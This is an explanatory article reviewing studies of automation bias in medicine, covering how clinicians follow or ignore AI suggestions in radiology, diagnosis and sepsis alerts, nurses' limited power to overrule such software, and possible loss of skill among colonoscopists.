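In a US experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

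Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased one lowered it by 11.3.

Half of the clinicians also saw an image explaining each prediction by showing what the model had relied on. Their accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference from the 11.3-point fall without explanations could be due to chance. Explanations ought to help most when the model is wrong, because they can expose bad reasoning. These ones plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

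A German-led experiment found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

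| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The experiment had no round without suggestions, so some of those images may have been difficult anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always change the woman's care, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. In a 2026 study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice less often, in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

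Chatbots can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT answers, and the other half could consult answers in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The group with planted errors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the drop in the affected ones was about 28 points.

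Using the chatbot was optional in that trial, and only about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on doctors who read the wrong answers was therefore probably larger than the reported effect.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones software makes on its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a dermatology study of 46 doctors from 21 countries, used a language model's own mistakes. Doctors kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they were right at first and the model was wrong. That is better than most of the results above, but these doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the model's.

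### When the software misses a cancer

The British study closest to real practice, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial product and the mistakes it actually made. It tested 10 readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, the same cases with the software, which marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked the readers' eye movements.

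The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without the software but only 39% with it. With the software, readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second on those images, which suggests that they searched a little less.

The software had wrongly marked the mammograms of another 14 women who didn't have cancer. Readers did better on these cases with the software, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers would have recalled unaided, but only two would have recalled after seeing the software's three false marks.

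The researchers conclude that companies should concentrate on reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms. That may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits both results. Readers may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, whatever the software marked, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The study can't rule this out because everyone read the cases unaided first.

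Less experienced readers may also be worse at dismissing false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the software wrongly marked a scan, the share of readings called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

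Even if readers become much less vigilant when they use AI in screening, they may miss few extra cancers as a result, because good software misses few. Suppose that 90 of 10,000 women have a visible cancer and the software marks 80 of them and misses 10. Based on the NHS readers' results, one reader would find about 7 of those 10 unaided and 4 with the software, or 3 fewer. If the same reader would overlook 16 of the other 80 unaided, the software's marks would have to help the reader find more than 3 of those 16 to increase the total number of cancers found. The Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists using AI found more cancers, suggests that this is possible.

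The loss would matter more if both British readers saw the same output, because an image the software left unmarked could reassure both.

### Ignoring correct advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave too little weight to AI. In the experiment, professional radiologists were sometimes shown the software's predictions and sometimes shown extra information about the patient that the software didn't have. The extra information improved their performance. The predictions could have improved it too, but on average they did not.

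Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave too little weight to the software's prediction, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

An invented example shows why the second error matters. A patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The software also reports a shadow. If its report were independent evidence of equal strength, the odds would triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the software has only detected the same shadow, the chance is still 25%. A radiologist can therefore give the software too much weight when it repeats what she has seen and too little when it has found something new.

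The researchers argue that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the software alone than to have a person use the software's help. This is awkward for British and American regulators, whose rules generally rely on the two working together.

AI assistance also affects some radiologists very differently from others, which averages don't show. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI didn't reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more than stronger ones. Whether the software was right mattered much more, since its errors made radiologists less accurate.

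This is compatible with the finding that experienced readers resist bad suggestions better. Experience may help a radiologist reject a planted error in a familiar task and still be a poor predictor of how much she gains from the tool overall. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will use a tool well, or that only its juniors need watching.

Some distrust comes from earlier products. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram readers, said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software. In the dermatology study with the language model, doctors switched to the model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right, and left the other 61 uncorrected.

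### How a reviewer can make good software worse

Catching errors doesn't guarantee better results if the reviewer also overrules the software when it is right. Suppose software gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. A doctor reviews every case and catches half of the 100 errors. If she never rejected a correct answer, 950 cases would end up right. But if she wrongly rejects 10% of the 900 correct answers, she fixes 50 cases and gets 90 others wrong, which leaves 860 right, 40 fewer than the software alone.

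In general, where *a* is the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of its correct answers she rejects:

final accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

| Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy, software right in 90% | Final accuracy, software right in 98% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 3% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 89.2% |

When the software is right 90% of the time, this reviewer helps only if she rejects fewer than about 5.6% of its correct answers. When it is right 98% of the time, the limit is about 1%. Human review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the software improves, unless reviewers improve too.

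The dermatologists who checked DERM's proposed discharges probably lowered its overall accuracy, but their review could still be worthwhile. Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, even though a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

### What makes clinicians follow or resist it

A clinician who answers before seeing the software's output has something to compare it with, but it isn't clear that this leads to better decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts that in the chatbot trial from the first section, diagnosis improved compared with ordinary resources whether the doctor or the chatbot answered first, but neither order clearly beat the chatbot working alone. Asking the doctor first also has a drawback if the chatbot can read her answer, since it then often repeated it.

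*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that time pressure mainly increased the size of errors caused by following wrong software advice, not their frequency. The experts used software to help estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, they switched sides of a 25% cut-off to follow the software 67 times, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The rate of harmful switches was about 7% with or without time pressure. That rate looks low partly because it counts all 560 assessments, including the many in which the software gave no wrong advice.

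Telling doctors how reliable an answer is seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers in Pakistan gave 72 doctors advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. Three other language models supplied the ratings. These models may be better at spotting planted errors than errors they would make themselves, so in a hospital they could rate some wrong answers green.

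Researchers at Imperial College London tested 86 intensive-care doctors in a written experiment with software that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The recommendations strongly influenced what the doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. Neither clinical experience nor attitude to AI predicted how much the advice influenced them.

The Imperial team also ran simulations in a mock hospital room, where doctors wore eye-tracking glasses and received both safe and unsafe recommendations. In one study of 38 doctors, most promptly rejected the unsafe ones, and many asked for senior help. This is the most encouraging result for human review, and the setting was more realistic than a written case. But a few doctors accepted an unsafe dose after an experimenter playing the bedside nurse encouraged them to. In a related study of 19 doctors, participants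 paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but no more attention to the explanations beside them. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were bore little relation to how long they looked at them.

The Imperial doctors may have done better than the radiologists because a dangerous dose stands out. Somebody who treats septic patients every week knows roughly what dose to expect, but a radiologist has no similar clue that the software has missed a tumour.

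In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But accountability could also push doctors to follow the software. In a 2025 American experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, members of the public judged a hypothetical lawsuit over a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed. About 73% sided with the patient if AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if AI had also missed it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on flags she doubts, and less reason to keep searching a scan that the software has cleared.

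### Nurses who say they cannot overrule it

Participants in experiments can reject any output, but some American nurses say that their employers don't let them do so. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members in early 2024. Where employers used software to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices generated assessments of pain or wounds, 29% said they could not change them.

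Half of the respondents said their employer used software to rate how ill patients were and predict how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those, 69% said the rating did not match their own. A low rating can mean fewer nurses on the next shift, which could affect every patient on the ward.

The survey shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in hospitals, and it doesn't describe its respondents as a random sample of American nurses. Even if nurses can't edit a score, they don't necessarily have to follow it. They can't edit a blood result either, but they can tell a doctor that it looks wrong.

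Clinicians can face pressure to follow the software even when they think it is wrong. At UC Davis Medical Center in California, nurses could not question a result from Epic's sepsis model without a doctor's approval, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024). The newspaper described a cancer nurse there who was sure an alert was wrong because her patient's leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count. She still drew blood for the sepsis tests because she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken.

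An Associated Press story from 2025 describes a case in Nevada in which software flagged a new patient for sepsis and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse realised that the patient was on dialysis and might not cope with that much fluid. The nurse's supervisor told him to follow the protocol, and the patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor stepped in.

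Hospitals reply that AI helps nurses work more efficiently and eases burnout and understaffing, according to Value the Markets' copy of that story, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. This doesn't answer the complaint about being overruled. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found its sepsis model improved outcomes and that its second version performs better, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Even if both of Epic's claims are true, the Nevada protocol could still have been unsafe for a patient on dialysis.

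Hospitals can reasonably make sepsis alerts hard to dismiss, because a nurse who wrongly ignores one can delay a patient's treatment by hours. Requiring a doctor to confirm the dismissal could add a useful check. But requiring the nurse to start treatment before the doctor has answered is dangerous, because the nurse must then in practice follow the alert as an order, even if the software is officially only advisory.

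Not all nurses are hostile to these tools. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, based on a survey of more than 500 American nurses, reports a strong belief in AI's potential but finds that AI has so far changed little about basic care. McKinsey advises health systems on using technology, so it has an interest in emphasising that potential.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

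Clinicians who rely on software for years might become worse at spotting its mistakes. The best-known evidence is from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the video during the examination. The study measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

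In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Critics pointed out that the study was observational and that other things had changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, 74% more than before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

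Doctors using the software in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided figure, even though AI usually increases detection in trials. This is another reason for caution. Either the software made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or something unrelated to skill had lowered detection for everyone. Three months is also a short time for a very experienced doctor to lose an ability. It seems at least as likely that doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the software's marks, which might disappear if they went back to working without it.

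Trainees could be more vulnerable, because they may never learn to read an image unaided. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial on the NHS mammogram study in which Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for particular care in training young radiologists. The Polish study provides little evidence about trainees, because all of its doctors had learned their skills before the software arrived.

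### From experiments to wards

Clinicians in most of these experiments probably saw wrong outputs more often than they would in practice. The software was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms in the German experiment, in half of the cases in Pakistan and in nearly half of the British test set. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the German radiologists were responding to a simulated system, not a tool in use at their hospital.

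It is less clear whether the experiments exaggerate how often clinicians accept a wrong output. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, which makes errors easier to catch. But she may be tired or interrupted, and she could trust software that has been right 50 times in a row more than software that is often wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language-model support have used fixed written cases, which leave out the questions a doctor would ask and the answers that might change her mind.

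Evidence from routine care suggests that clinicians readily overrule alarms. Prescribers at Johns Hopkins rejected most of the sepsis alerts they assessed, and triage nurses at Yale did not accept every level the software suggested. But sepsis alerts are often false, so staff get plenty of practice at dismissing them. That gives them no practice at questioning the software when it raises no alert.

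The LungIMPACT results are weak evidence for that worry. NHS readers reported an abnormality in 40% of the lung cancer patients whose X-rays the software had classed as normal, compared with 89% of those it had flagged. Much of that gap must come from differences between the X-rays, because a tumour too faint for the software to detect is often too faint for a person to see, and some tumours would not have been visible at all.
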